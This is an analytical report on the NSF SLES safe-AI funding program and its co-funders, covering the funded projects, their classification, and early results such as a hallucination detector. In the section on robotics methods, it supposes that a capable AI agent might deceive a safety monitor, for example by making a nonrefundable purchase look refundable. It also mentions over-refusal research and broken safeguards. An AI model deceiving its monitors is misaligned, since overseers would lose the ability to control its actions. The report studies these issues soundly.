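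NSF has offered other partners very different terms. It set up a Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon to study problems such as bias and lack of transparency in AI systems (NSF 2019). In 2020 it joined the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, in a program on the theory of deep learning, the basis of most modern AI (NSF 2020). Five foundations later helped pay for ReDDDoT, a program on building ethical, legal and social considerations into new technologies: Pivotal Ventures, Siegel Family Endowment, the Ford Foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The foundations' terms appear in NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2024).

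| Program | Outside share | Partner's role in drafting | Partner's role in selection | Partner's access to proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | $5 million of $20 million | A year of negotiation with NSF; exact role not public | Observes the review | Proposals, unattributed reviews, panel summaries |
| Fairness in AI (Amazon) | Half, up to $10 million over three years | Early talks with NSF about the idea; exact role not public | None, and may not observe | None; receives only totals |
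| Deep learning (Simons) | Half, up to $10 million of $20 million | Not stated | Recommends reviewers and observes panels | Proposals and unattributed reviews |
| ReDDDoT (five foundations) | Not stated; $16 million planned in all | Not stated | None, and does not intend to observe panels | May receive information on proposals under consideration, with unattributed reviews or panel summaries |

Amazon had the least access before the awards. NSF would tell the company how many proposals had arrived, how many had received each rating, and how many organizations had submitted them. Amazon could not have told from those numbers whether the program was funding the right research.

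Amazon's position was much stronger after the awards than before. It paid its share directly to the winning teams under its own agreements. It could require phone calls, meetings, on-site reviews and reports in its own format, though NSF did not pass on the reports that teams sent to the agency. Amazon researchers could advise a project if the team agreed, with the understanding that they would not try to direct it. The company also received a royalty-free license to inventions from the joint research. Open Philanthropy's arrangement was roughly the opposite: it had plenty to read before the awards but received only information from NSF's reports afterwards.

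Paying the teams directly also made Amazon's contribution harder for the public to track. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the agency's award listings show only NSF's part of each budget, so they omit the amount Amazon added.

Amazon's contribution to the call is harder to establish. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, an article about the first awards, NSF recalled that it and Amazon had "struck up a conversation" more than a year earlier about funding a program on fairness. So Amazon had discussed the program's subject with NSF, even though it could not read any of the proposals. The partners also planned several rounds from the start, so both could see which projects won and consider whether the wording needed to change before NSF (2021) issued the last version of the solicitation. Open Philanthropy did not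 have that opportunity because SLES had only one call.

The Simons Foundation had the most influence over selection. NSF led the review, but program directors from both organizations managed the program, and a Simons employee was listed among the program officers applicants could contact. Simons staff also recommended reviewers and watched the panels. Each of the two winning teams would then resubmit its proposal to Simons and receive two equal awards, one from each funder.

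A team that had planned on both awards would have struggled to do the same work with only one. Simons may therefore have had something close to a veto, although under the call, the recommended proposals were expected to receive joint funding. In a later program with Simons to fund a research institute joining mathematics and biology, NSF accepted full proposals only from teams that both funders had invited after a review of shorter preliminary proposals.

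The ReDDDoT foundations' role was less clear. NSF said that they would not take part in merit review and "do not intend to serve as panel observers", but it reserved the right to show them information about proposals "under consideration for funding". That phrase implies that the foundations could see material before NSF had made its decisions, when their comments might still have affected the outcome. NSF did not say in the call whether it wanted comments.

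How much the foundations contributed to drafting is equally unclear. NSF called the program a collaboration with them, but also tied it to a section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, so at least some of the program's direction came from Congress. When it announced the first awards, NSF had put more than $18 million into 44 teams, somewhat more than it had planned.

These programs show that NSF had no general rule against letting a co-funder influence selection. NSF could have let Open Philanthropy recommend reviewers, an option it had offered Simons three years earlier. Open Philanthropy could then have suggested an interpretability researcher for the panel that judged the bank team, whereas under Amazon's terms it would not have known that the team existed.

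Conflict of interest explains the differences better than the size of the contribution, since Amazon and Simons each paid half and ended up at opposite extremes. Amazon sells AI systems that the grantees might criticize, while a mathematical theory of deep learning is unlikely to embarrass the Simons Foundation. Open Philanthropy did not sell AI systems either, but it had strong views about which safety research mattered and already funded many of the people doing it, so NSF may have worried about favoritism. Open Philanthropy may also have been content to observe and never asked for a larger role.

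### Benkler's objection to Amazon's part in the fairness program

Although Amazon was excluded from the review, Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticized its part in the program in *Nature* in May 2019. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, Benkler (2019) accepted that companies have an essential contribution to make to the future of AI, but argued that they must not keep the power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". Benkler wanted organizations that work on fair AI to have public funding, peer review and openness to civil society, and thought it was a mistake to hope that industry money would fill the gap "without corrupting the process".

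As an alternative, Benkler also proposed that governments demand that companies put data into protected databases for independent, publicly funded researchers to use, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). Researchers would then get the data they need without the companies helping to set the questions.

In an emailed response that AIwire printed, NSF argued that partnerships bring practical problems and industry expertise to university researchers, and that many organizations besides Amazon would benefit from research on fairness. It repeated that Amazon would play no role in choosing proposals. It also said the program would support basic research with open results, and that Amazon's researchers could be involved in a project only at the grantee's request or with their consent.

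Amazon declined to comment on the program, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. Natarajan (2019) had announced the program on Amazon's behalf before Benkler's article appeared, in *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research*. He wrote that NSF would choose the awards independently and that Amazon needed to work closely with academics to keep bias out of AI systems.

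NSF's reply is a good answer to a charge of favoritism in the awards, but Benkler's main complaint was about framing. A company that helps choose a program's subject partly frames the research, whoever picks the winners. NSF's own account of its early conversation with Amazon supports this objection, as does the 2019 call's promise that funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That goal would please a company that sells AI, but might be less welcome to a researcher who suspects that some of these systems should not be used at all.

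The evidence that Amazon softened the program is still weak. NSF also asked for research on accountability and on detecting bias in systems already in use, which could have produced results that Amazon disliked. An agency that wants to promote technology could easily have written the sentence about acceptance without Amazon's prompting.

Nicholas Weber, a University of Washington academic who studies research funding, pointed out that some researchers would refuse Amazon's money to avoid a conflict of interest, and so lose access to a federal program ideally suited to their work. Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows* reported his objection and the reply from NSF spokesman Robert Margetta that the agency had evaluated the partnership to make sure it gave Amazon no competitive advantage.

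Margetta did not answer Weber's point. If the company's sharpest critics stay away, the program will lean toward milder research before review begins, and keeping Amazon off the panel won't bring them back. Weber was less persuasive in warning that Amazon would learn about the people and institutions that applied, because NSF had agreed to name only the winners to the company.

Some researchers welcomed the money. Bill Howe, also at the University of Washington, told the same reporter that a program specifically on AI fairness had been "a long time coming". Without Amazon's money, NSF might have started the program later or made it smaller, so the purely public funding Benkler preferred could have meant less fairness research, at least for a while.

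If Benkler is right about framing, the observer rule in SLES limited Open Philanthropy less than it seems to. The rule did not cover the year of negotiation before the call, when a co-funder had its best chance to decide what the program would be about. But Benkler was worried about companies that study their own products, and that worry does not fully apply to a philanthropy.

### What NSF gave up by protecting selection

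NSF had good reasons to keep its partners out of the decisions. Taxpayers were due to provide three-quarters of the SLES money, and applicants needed to trust that their chances did not depend on pleasing a private funder. Open Philanthropy also funded many potential applicants, so a vote would have let it steer public money to its own grantees. Agencies can badly mishandle private funding. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health ended a trial of moderate drinking after learning that its staff had courted alcohol companies to fund it.

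The same rule left Open Philanthropy little way to correct drift during selection. SLES was especially prone to drift at that stage because its call was so broad. If NSF had required every project to address unintended objectives, the panels' choices could have done little harm to Open Philanthropy's purpose.

It would have been difficult to let Open Philanthropy use this power well without also letting it misuse it. A co-funder might argue for the bank team over the robot team because the bank team's research is closer to the program's purpose, because the co-funder already funds that team's professor, or because the project supports the co-funder's favorite theory. In each case, the program officer would hear that the bank team's proposal was the better fit. The co-funder might not be sure of its own motives either.

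NSF had options between giving Open Philanthropy a vote on awards and giving it no say. One was to let it recommend reviewers, as Simons could, which changes the expertise on a panel but leaves the judgment to the panelists. Another was to invite it to comment in writing on the balance of the portfolio, after the panels had met but before the program officers made their recommendations, and to publish the comment with the awards. Outsiders could then have checked whether the co-funder was defending the program's purpose or promoting its friends.

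A co-funder's recommended reviewers may share its blind spots, and a program officer who hopes for more money may treat the co-funder's comment as an instruction. Publishing the comment would help more with the second problem than the first. Under the terms NSF published, Open Philanthropy's staff could have watched a panel reject every proposal on advanced AI and known why, but they would have had no recognized way to object before NSF signed the grants.

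## What the funded projects were

NSF awarded grants to at least 21 SLES projects, 11 in the first round and 10 or more in the second. About half of the known projects involve vehicles and robots, and three involve language models or other generative AI.

These numbers depend on how one sorts the projects. In the tables below, a project's system is the one on which the team planned to test its methods. If the team hasn't publicly named a test system, the title or summary decides, and a project that could apply to many kinds of machine counts as general. The safety problem depends on what the team wants to produce:

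- Unfamiliar conditions: a way to notice or cope with inputs, events or faults outside the system's training.
- Constraint violation: a controller or training method that keeps the system within stated limits.
- Verification: a proof, test or measurement of how safe the system is.
- Unintended objectives: a way to find or fix a mismatch between what the system pursues and what people want.

Most teams work on more than one of these problems, but each project counts only once, under the problem that seems central.

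### The first round

NSF announced the first 11 projects in October 2023. They shared $10.9 million, a little under $1 million each, and involved 15 institutions.

| Project | Institutions | System | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware learning "in the wild" | Wisconsin-Madison | Machine learning in general | Unfamiliar conditions |
| Vision-based safety supervisor | Princeton | Vehicles and robots | Constraint violation |
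| Distributional shift in power systems | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power grids | Unfamiliar conditions |
| Safe distributional reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning in general | Constraint violation |
| Specification-guided reinforcement learning (SpecsRL) | Pennsylvania | Vehicles and robots | Constraint violation |
| Theory of generative AI safety | Harvard | Generative models | Unintended objectives |
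| Guaranteed tubes for safe learning (DeSimplex) | Illinois, South Carolina | Vehicles and robots | Constraint violation |
| Offline design and online adaptation | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Vehicles and robots | Unfamiliar conditions |
| CRASH | Virginia | Vehicles and robots | Verification |
| Qualitative and quantitative safety assessment | Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | Vehicles and robots | Verification |
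| Safety constraints in sequential generation | UCLA, Illinois | Generative models | Verification |

Several of these teams use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high score. The system learns partly from its mistakes, which is a problem because some mistakes are too dangerous to make even once. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole range of possible results instead of just the average, so it can give weight to a rare disaster.

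*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, an article from Penn's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, describes the SpecsRL team's plan to teach a robot to cook pasta and set a table without accidents. The researchers first write the task as a logical sequence of things to do and things to avoid, and attach pictures that show what each item means, such as water boiling or water spilling. They then develop ways for the robot to estimate its own uncertainty and check its work as it goes. Finally, they construct the situations most likely to make the robot fail, and test it in simulation and in a mock kitchen.

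In DeSimplex, a learned controller usually drives the car or flies the drone because it performs better. When it can't be trusted, the system hands control to a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees. Taylor Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, reported that the team hoped to experiment with electric cars and quadrotors by the third year.

The Nebraska and Augusta team wants to determine whether a vehicle meets a safety requirement and to put a number on how safe it is. The number helps when the surroundings are too uncertain to ever guarantee that the vehicle meets the requirement. The team planned to try its methods on F1Tenth cars, which are small autonomous vehicles.

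Of the projects in NSF's announcement, only Harvard's and UCLA's are about generative AI or text generation. The Harvard summary mentions ChatGPT. The UCLA summary refers only to "AI programs", but the project's title includes "sequential generation", which means producing output one piece at a time, as language models do with words. UCLA's Cho-Jui Hsieh later presented work on "sequential generative models" at a meeting of SLES grantees, which supports this reading.

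Longer descriptions of the other projects don't raise the count above two. GRASP Lab's article opens with ChatGPT and its rivals but goes on to describe the kitchen robot. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a four-legged search-and-rescue robot in Penn's other project, although the project's researchers intend their methods to apply widely. Of the first-round projects left out, Wisconsin's has the strongest case for being counted, because its work on detecting data unlike anything in a model's training could apply to chatbots as easily as to cameras.

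### The second round

The best guide to the 2024 awards is the program for the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, which grantees held in Philadelphia in February 2025. The program lists short talks by 21 SLES researchers. Twelve belong to first-round teams, which leaves nine second-round projects.

A tenth project, from the University of Delaware, is the least certain entry. The team's poster, Peng, Shi and Yang's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, describes work on self-driving cars, and its title nearly matches the program's name. The Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Council Member Weisong Shi Awarded Two NSF Grants for Autonomous Research* (2024) dates Shi's grants to August 2024, the right time for a second-round award, but doesn't name SLES.

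| Project | Institutions | System | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based and model-free learning | Cornell, Georgia Tech | Vehicles and robots | Unfamiliar conditions |
| Testing and repairing autonomous vehicles | Purdue, George Mason | Vehicles and robots | Verification |
| Model, hardware and system safety in autonomous vehicles | Delaware | Vehicles and robots | Unfamiliar conditions |
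| Safe multi-agent systems | Southern California | Vehicles and robots | Constraint violation |
| Robots that help older people at home | New Hampshire | Vehicles and robots | Constraint violation |
| Safe reward and policy learning | Utah | Reinforcement learning in general | Unintended objectives |
| Aligning agent and human norms | Oregon State | Agents in general | Unintended objectives |
| Safe graph neural networks (NetSafe) | Illinois | Machine learning in general | Unfamiliar conditions |
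| Long-term safety of human-AI ecosystems | Ohio State | Machine learning in general | Unintended objectives |
| Safe foundation models | Illinois | Generative models | Verification |

The list is probably incomplete. The short talks left out Princeton's first-round project, so they may also have left out second-round projects besides Delaware's. But NSF had planned at most nine awards per round and made 11 in the first, so the list is unlikely to be missing many. NSF's award database would show whether any are missing.

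Amounts are available for four of the ten projects. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that the University of Illinois received $800,000 for safe foundation models, and *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) reports another $800,000 for NetSafe. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists an award of $1,499,417, just under the program's limit. Daniel Brown of Utah lists $439,425 for his project. The four amounts total $3,538,842, so if NSF spent the $10 million it had planned for the year, the other six projects shared about $6.5 million.

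NSF can give each university in a collaboration its own award, so it is easy to count a project twice. Cornell's award, 2415478, and Georgia Tech's, 2415479, pay for a single project. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine computing with physical machinery, lists award 2416835 under Tianyi Zhang of Purdue, but its list of posters puts the same award under Bo Han of George Mason. FindGrants, a commercial search site, shows the abstract of the Nebraska and Augusta project under a new number, 2612141. A search for titles beginning with "SLES:" would therefore return more entries than there are projects.

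It is similarly unclear what some first-round amounts cover. The $750,000 listed for Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* could be that university's share or the total for all three universities. Augusta's $270,913 is clearly a share.

### How the two rounds compare

| | First round | Second round, known projects |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | | |
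| Vehicles and robots | 6 | 5 |
| Power grids | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning and agents in general | 1 | 2 |
| Other machine learning in general | 1 | 2 |
| Language and other generative models | 2 | 1 |
| **Safety problem** | | |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Constraint violation | 4 | 2 |
| Verification | 3 | 2 |
| Unintended objectives | 1 | 3 |

The program didn't move toward language models as they became more important. NSF received the first proposals six months after ChatGPT's release, so few academics may have had a plan for studying language models ready. They had another eight months before the second deadline, in January 2024, but only one of the ten known projects is about language models.

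Sorting the projects by safety problem gives a different picture. Projects on unintended objectives rose from one to three in the second round, and none of those three studies a language model. Someone who worries that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goal could reasonably prefer the second round, even though it had fewer generative AI projects. But the numbers are small, and two of the three classifications are disputable.

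### Two projects that could go either way

Utah's project could count as robotics or as alignment. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025), a set of slides from the grantees' meeting, includes the heading "The Alignment Problem". Brown works on systems that infer what people want from demonstrations and other feedback. He wants probabilistic limits on how badly such a system can perform, tests of whether it has learned the right thing, and methods for acting well under uncertainty.

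To see how such a limit might work, suppose a robot watches someone load a dishwasher and keeps 100 equally plausible guesses about what the person cares about, such as speed or keeping the glasses from touching. The robot then scores a plan under every guess. If the plan comes within 5 percent of the best possible score under 95 of them, the robot can report 95 percent confidence that the plan is at most 5 percent worse than ideal. That confidence depends on the guesses being good. If the person mainly cares about not waking a baby, and none of the guesses includes noise, the robot will be wrongly confident in its plan.

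A developer could use the same approach on a chatbot trained from people's ratings, not just on a robot with arms, so the table puts the Utah project under reinforcement learning in general. But Brown's slides also feature a paper that was a finalist for an award at a conference on human-robot interaction. Sorting by the researcher's field would move the project to vehicles and robots, raising that group from 11 projects to 12.

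Ohio State's project is harder to classify by the safety problem it addresses. In *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, Xueru Zhang (2025) studies what happens when people respond to an algorithm's decisions about them. In one example, people manipulate their data to qualify for a welfare program in Colombia.

A welfare office might use a model to estimate poverty from a questionnaire. Families learn that owning a refrigerator lowers their chances of getting aid, so they stop reporting refrigerators. This could be classed as a problem of unfamiliar conditions, because the model now receives answers unlike those in its training data. But the office wanted to find poor families and has ended up rewarding those who hide their refrigerators, which is closer to an unintended objective. The table uses this second description because the model itself causes the change, and retraining it on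 the new answers could just lead to more concealment. Under the first description, the second funding round would have two projects on unintended objectives instead of three.

Harvard's place in the table is also generous, although its goal of keeping generative AI to its intended behavior sounds like work on unintended objectives. Hanlin Zhang's talk for the project was about watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output so that people can recognize it later. Watermarking helps with misuse but reveals little about what a system is trying to do.

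### The one known language-model project of 2024

Han Zhao and Tong Zhang's project at Illinois fits the co-funder's purpose more clearly than most. According to Adams, they want a language model to respond properly to rare and unfamiliar requests, give consistent answers in similar situations, and serve the user's objectives, particularly by avoiding false or misleading information. They call this last aim "alignment safety".

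People who rate a model's answers are slow and often disagree, so Zhao and Zhang want measures that a computer can calculate from the output. These measures would be based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

In an invented example, a patient asks a model about a dose, and in ten trials it answers 10 mg every time. When the patient rewords the question, the model answers 10 mg seven times and 20 mg three times. Turning the second set of answers into the first means moving 30 percent of them by 10 mg, so the distance between the sets is 0.3 × 10 = 3 mg. A perfectly consistent model would score zero. Real answers are sentences, so the researchers also need a way to measure how much two sentences differ in meaning.

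A model that gave the same wrong dose every time would also score zero. Zhao and Zhang plan to deal with this partly by checking answers against internet documents. Once they find bad behavior, they can retrain an open model to make that behavior less likely, or prompt a closed model repeatedly until it does better.

This is useful for a chatbot that invents medical facts. It would help less with supervising a much more capable system, since there may be no document against which to check its new research result or business plan. Still, the project is about the kind of model that worries Open Philanthropy, and one of its three aims is a form of alignment. New Hampshire's home-help robot received nearly twice as much money.

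### Whether the abstracts show where Open Philanthropy's money went

NSF's public abstracts may indicate which projects received Open Philanthropy's $5 million. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* reproduces the abstract for the first-round project on small self-driving cars, which credits "a partnership between the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy". CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* reproduces the abstract of Georgia Tech's second-round award, which contains no such credit.

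NSF may have charged Open Philanthropy's money to particular awards and labeled those awards. If so, some of the money paid for checking whether a small car avoids collisions, which is about as far from advanced AI as any SLES project. Alternatively, NSF may have credited its partner throughout the first round and stopped by the second, or different program officers may have used different wording. Two abstracts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

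The credit also omits Good Ventures, so it is not a careful record of who paid. NSF probably pooled the money. If so, every project received some of Open Philanthropy's share, and it makes little sense to ask which ones Open Philanthropy paid for.

Even knowing exactly which funder paid for each project would not tell us much about influence. If NSF had charged the Nebraska project to Open Philanthropy and the Harvard project to its own budget, it could have swapped the funding sources without changing what either team did.

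In the universities' own publicity, the Illinois articles by Tucker and by Adams on language models and GRASP Lab's article on SpecsRL mention only NSF as a funder, so their readers would not know that SLES had a private funder.

### Fit to the call

NSF asked for learning-enabled systems that stay safe in rare or unfamiliar conditions, with rigorous evidence that they do. Nearly every funded project offers something of this kind. No project appears to have been funded just for making a model more accurate, although some were close to the limits of the call's scope.

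One of the funded projects, *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025), studies graph neural networks, which learn from things connected to each other, such as bank accounts that exchange payments. It defines safety as "Performance Assurance against Hazards", where the hazards are outside disturbances and changes in the data. NSF had ruled out safety that is mainly a by-product of better performance. The project seems to comply, because it aims for performance that holds up when conditions change, which is what NSF meant by safe generalization. A strict reviewer might still have objected to a definition of safety that includes performance.

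The UCLA team also promised to help "prevent bias and discrimination", which overlaps with NSF's separate program on fairness. Harvard's watermarking talk touched on security, because the obvious question about a watermark is whether someone can remove it. Neither is a serious departure from the program's subject, since a project can have benefits outside that subject and a five-minute talk may cover only one part of a grant.

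The wording of an abstract is a poor guide to how well a project fits the program. Georgia Tech's abstract opens with systems "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities" and with the criticism that developers evaluate them "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". Those phrases come from NSF's call and, before that, almost certainly from the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The project itself combines model-based learning, in which a system predicts the results of its actions, with model-free learning, in which it learns from experience what works. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, planned to evaluate this combination in a miniature city with robotic cars.

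Within about three years, a passage written to interest academics in the hazards of increasingly powerful AI was used to introduce a project on model cars. The applicants did nothing improper, and their project does monitor for unsafe behavior, as the call asked. But someone who searched the abstracts for AI safety language would greatly overestimate how much of the portfolio was about advanced AI.

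### The case that the program drifted

The portfolio looks much worse when measured against Open Philanthropy's purpose. Only five of the 21 known projects relate fairly directly to advanced AI: the three on generative models, and the ones at Utah and Oregon State, which study the gap between what an agent does and what people want. Wisconsin's project might be a sixth. Projects like Delaware's are at the other extreme. Its researchers want to protect self-driving cars from bad predictions, faulty chips and late decisions, and Shi's eventual goal is a predictable operating system for autonomous vehicles.

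The grant amounts show the same pattern. NSF capped each grant at $1.5 million, so Harvard and the UCLA team received at most $3 million between them. With the $800,000 for Illinois, known spending on generative models is at most $3.8 million, less than Open Philanthropy alone contributed. Adding Utah's grant and the largest possible one for Oregon State raises the maximum to about $5.7 million, out of a planned $20 million. Missing second-round projects could change these totals, but probably not by much. If two more language-model projects were found, generative AI would still account for only five of 23 projects.

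People close to the program seem to have noticed this gap. The ASSET Center advertised the 2025 meeting as a way "to broaden the scope of SLES" by including themes from mainstream AI research. In the resulting report, *Science of Safe AI*, Rajeev Alur and his colleagues wrote that they had invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing because most grantees came from control theory and related fields.

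The same report describes the grantees as people selected to advance "rigorous approaches to safety of autonomous systems". The call had been broader and allowed work on language models as well as vehicles. By 2025, grantees were describing the purpose of SLES as the kind of work it had mostly funded. Drift is hardest to detect when this happens, because the portfolio then matches its description. However, Alur's report summarized a workshop and was not an NSF policy document, and its contributors wanted the field to broaden.

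It isn't clear whether the imbalance arose among the applicants or during selection. NSF's reviewers chose a disproportionately large share of the generative AI proposals if nine in ten proposals were about robots, but rejected most of them if half were about language models. Shi's account gives some support to the view that the imbalance arose among the applicants. Shi called the two NSF grants a direct result of Delaware's testbed, which has three autonomous vehicles and an indoor track. Penn had its mock kitchen, and Cornell its miniature city. Researchers with such facilities had good reason to apply because they could easily fill in the call's validation section.

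### Whether methods from robotics carry over

The best defense of the portfolio is that control engineers have spent decades on a problem that AI developers are only starting to face. A chatbot that just answers questions can do harm only through what it says. An AI agent that books travel, moves money or runs other software takes a series of actions, each of which changes what it can safely do next, much as steering and braking do for a car on a wet road.

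In *Human–AI Safety* (2024), Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac, who both attended the grantees' meeting, propose combining control engineering and generative AI to build systems that anticipate and avoid dangerous interactions. Control engineers know how to analyze feedback between a machine and the people around it, but they tend to use rigid models of human behavior. Generative AI has much richer models of people but no mature way to analyze that feedback.

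*From Refusal to Recovery* looks for ways to return AI agents to safety when refusing to continue would be dangerous. Most safeguards for generative AI classify an output as acceptable or not, and the system refuses to continue if it is unacceptable. But stopping can itself be dangerous, as it would be for a car in the middle of a junction. The paper treats the safety of AI agents as a problem of making sequences of decisions.

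DeSimplex's backup controller shows how such a transfer might work. Suppose a shopping agent must not spend more than $500 a month and has already spent $380 that it can't get back. If it is about to buy a nonrefundable ticket for $150, which would bring the total to $530, a monitor hands control to a simpler program that looks for a refundable ticket or asks the customer. The monitor can ignore refundable purchases because the agent can still undo them. A car's monitor similarly checks whether there is still room to stop.

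The example works because the limit is a number. The customer also doesn't want the agent to book a trip she will regret, but nobody can express that as a number. *Science of Safe AI*, by Alur and his colleagues, notes that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. Monitoring a system in use is also difficult, because the monitor often has no correct answer to compare with.

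Many of the worst fears about advanced AI concern properties of this sort, such as whether a system is honest or is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Robotics methods are still of some use here, because a spending limit would contain some of the damage from an agent with the wrong goal. But the usual mathematics of braking distances doesn't allow for deception. A car's learned controller has no reason to hide anything from the monitor, while a very capable agent might find a way to make a nonrefundable ticket look refundable.

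SpecsRL and Utah's project seem more promising in this respect than DeSimplex or CRASH, because they address how to tell a machine what people want when a formula isn't enough. The Penn team's pictures of spilled water are a small step toward specifying something by its meaning. The vehicle projects would need more adaptation. The researchers had other uses in mind. Xiaofeng Wang of the DeSimplex team listed transportation, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure, and Dinesh Jayaraman of SpecsRL hoped that within ten years his mother would have a robot to do her kitchen chores.

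## What the funded researchers published

By the spring of 2025, about eighteen months after NSF announced the first awards, SLES researchers had built a detector for false chatbot answers, measured how often chatbots refuse harmless requests, and broken several existing safeguards. They had produced few of the guarantees for language models that they promised in their project summaries. Most of the robotics teams were still working on robots, while Wisconsin's project on unfamiliar inputs had moved most clearly toward language models, probably because the whole field was moving that way.

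### Conformal prediction and the Pennsylvania robots

SpecsRL, Penn's kitchen-robot project, has the word "conformal" in its full title. Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to calculate a bound on its next one. It suits machine learning because it doesn't require understanding how the system makes its predictions.

Suppose a robot uses a camera to estimate how far its gripper is from a pot of boiling water. Researchers compare its estimates with the true distance in nine trials. In order of size, the errors are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 12 centimeters. The researchers want a margin that will cover the next error at least 80 percent of the time.

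They add one to the number of trials, which gives 10, and multiply by 0.8, which gives 8. The margin is therefore the eighth-smallest error, 7 centimeters. If the robot next estimates that the pot is 30 centimeters away, it should assume the true distance is between 23 and 37 centimeters and move as if it were 23.

The guarantee holds because, if the tenth trial is like the first nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank when all ten errors are ordered from smallest to largest. In eight of those ranks, it is at most 7 centimeters. In general, with *n* past errors and a tolerated failure rate *α*, the margin is the past error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

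Stricter guarantees need more data. A 95 percent guarantee would require the tenth-smallest error, but the researchers have only nine, so they would have to run at least 19 trials. Long tasks need even more data because they depend on many estimates. If cooking pasta depends on ten such estimates and each can fail 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 100 percent. To keep that chance to at most 10 percent, each estimate can fail only 1 percent of the time, which takes at least 99 trials.

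The guarantee is also an average over situations. A robot that was always right in clear air and wrong half the time in steam would still meet the 80 percent standard if steam appeared in no more than 40 percent of trials. The guarantee also requires the next trial to resemble the earlier ones, so the first nine errors may be a poor guide to the tenth if the robot is moved to a dim kitchen with a different stove.

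This is a problem for SLES, because NSF asked for systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. *Science of Safe AI*, the report on the grantees' 2025 workshop, criticizes statistical guarantees in general as brittle when inputs change and liable to miss rare events. The SpecsRL team plans to have the robot check its own work and to search for situations that make it fail, which would partly address the problem.

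Both Penn teams were still working on control and robotics at the time of the workshop. Dinesh Jayaraman spoke about safety for "vision-based robot learners," according to the ASSET Center's program. Nikolai Matni, who leads Penn's other project with George Pappas, spoke about domain randomization, in which engineers train a controller on many varied versions of a machine or its surroundings. A walking robot might practice with different loads and on more or less slippery floors so that it can handle whichever it meets. Matni's title calls the technique "sample efficient," meaning it needs relatively little data.

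That follows the original plan closely. Matni had told GRASP Lab that people were already doing versions of the team's proposal "ad hoc all over the place", and that the project could formalize them. The team also wanted a theory of which data matter most for safety. For example, a robot learns much more from one slip on a patch of oil than from another hour of walking on flat ground.

### Wisconsin's detector for false answers

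The Wisconsin team had promised algorithms that detect unusual data. In 2025 its leader, Sharon Li, and four co-authors published a method for detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. The method, described in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du et al., 2025), uses the model's internal activity to find them, much as the invented bank team proposed to do.

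A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which change from layer to layer. The lists for true and false answers overlap heavily, because developers train models to predict the next word, which rewards fluency more than accuracy. To separate them, Park and colleagues train one extra list, called a steering vector, which has about 4,000 numbers for the smaller models they tested. After the model writes an answer, they run the text through it again and add the vector at an early or middle layer. The later layers process the altered numbers, and the resulting lists for true and false answers point in different directions.

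Training has two stages. The researchers begin with 32 labeled answers, or 64 for some sets of questions, and adjust the vector until the true answers cluster around one direction and the false ones around another. They then use the vector to label a larger pool of unlabeled answers. They assign these labels with optimal transport, which the Illinois language-model team had also planned to use, and require the proportion of true answers to match the proportion in the labeled examples. They keep the 128 least uncertain labels and train again. On TruthfulQA, one of the four sets of questions, about 95 percent of those 128 labels were correct.

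To judge a new answer, the detector measures how closely the answer lines up with the "true" direction (*a*) and the "false" direction (*b*), then calculates

score = e^(*κa*) / (e^(*κa*) + e^(*κb*)),

where *κ* controls how sharply the score responds. Suppose *κ* is 10. Without steering, a true answer might have alignments of 0.51 and 0.49, for a score of 55 percent, which is barely better than a coin toss. If steering changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 88 percent.

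Park and colleagues tested the detector on four open models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The table gives results for the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. Each number is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50.

| Questions | Earlier method, no labels for training (HaloScope) | Earlier method, all answers labeled (SAPLMA) | Steering vector, 32 or 64 labels | Steering vector, all answers labeled |
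|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 70.6 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 77.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| NQ Open | 62.7 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 78.0 |

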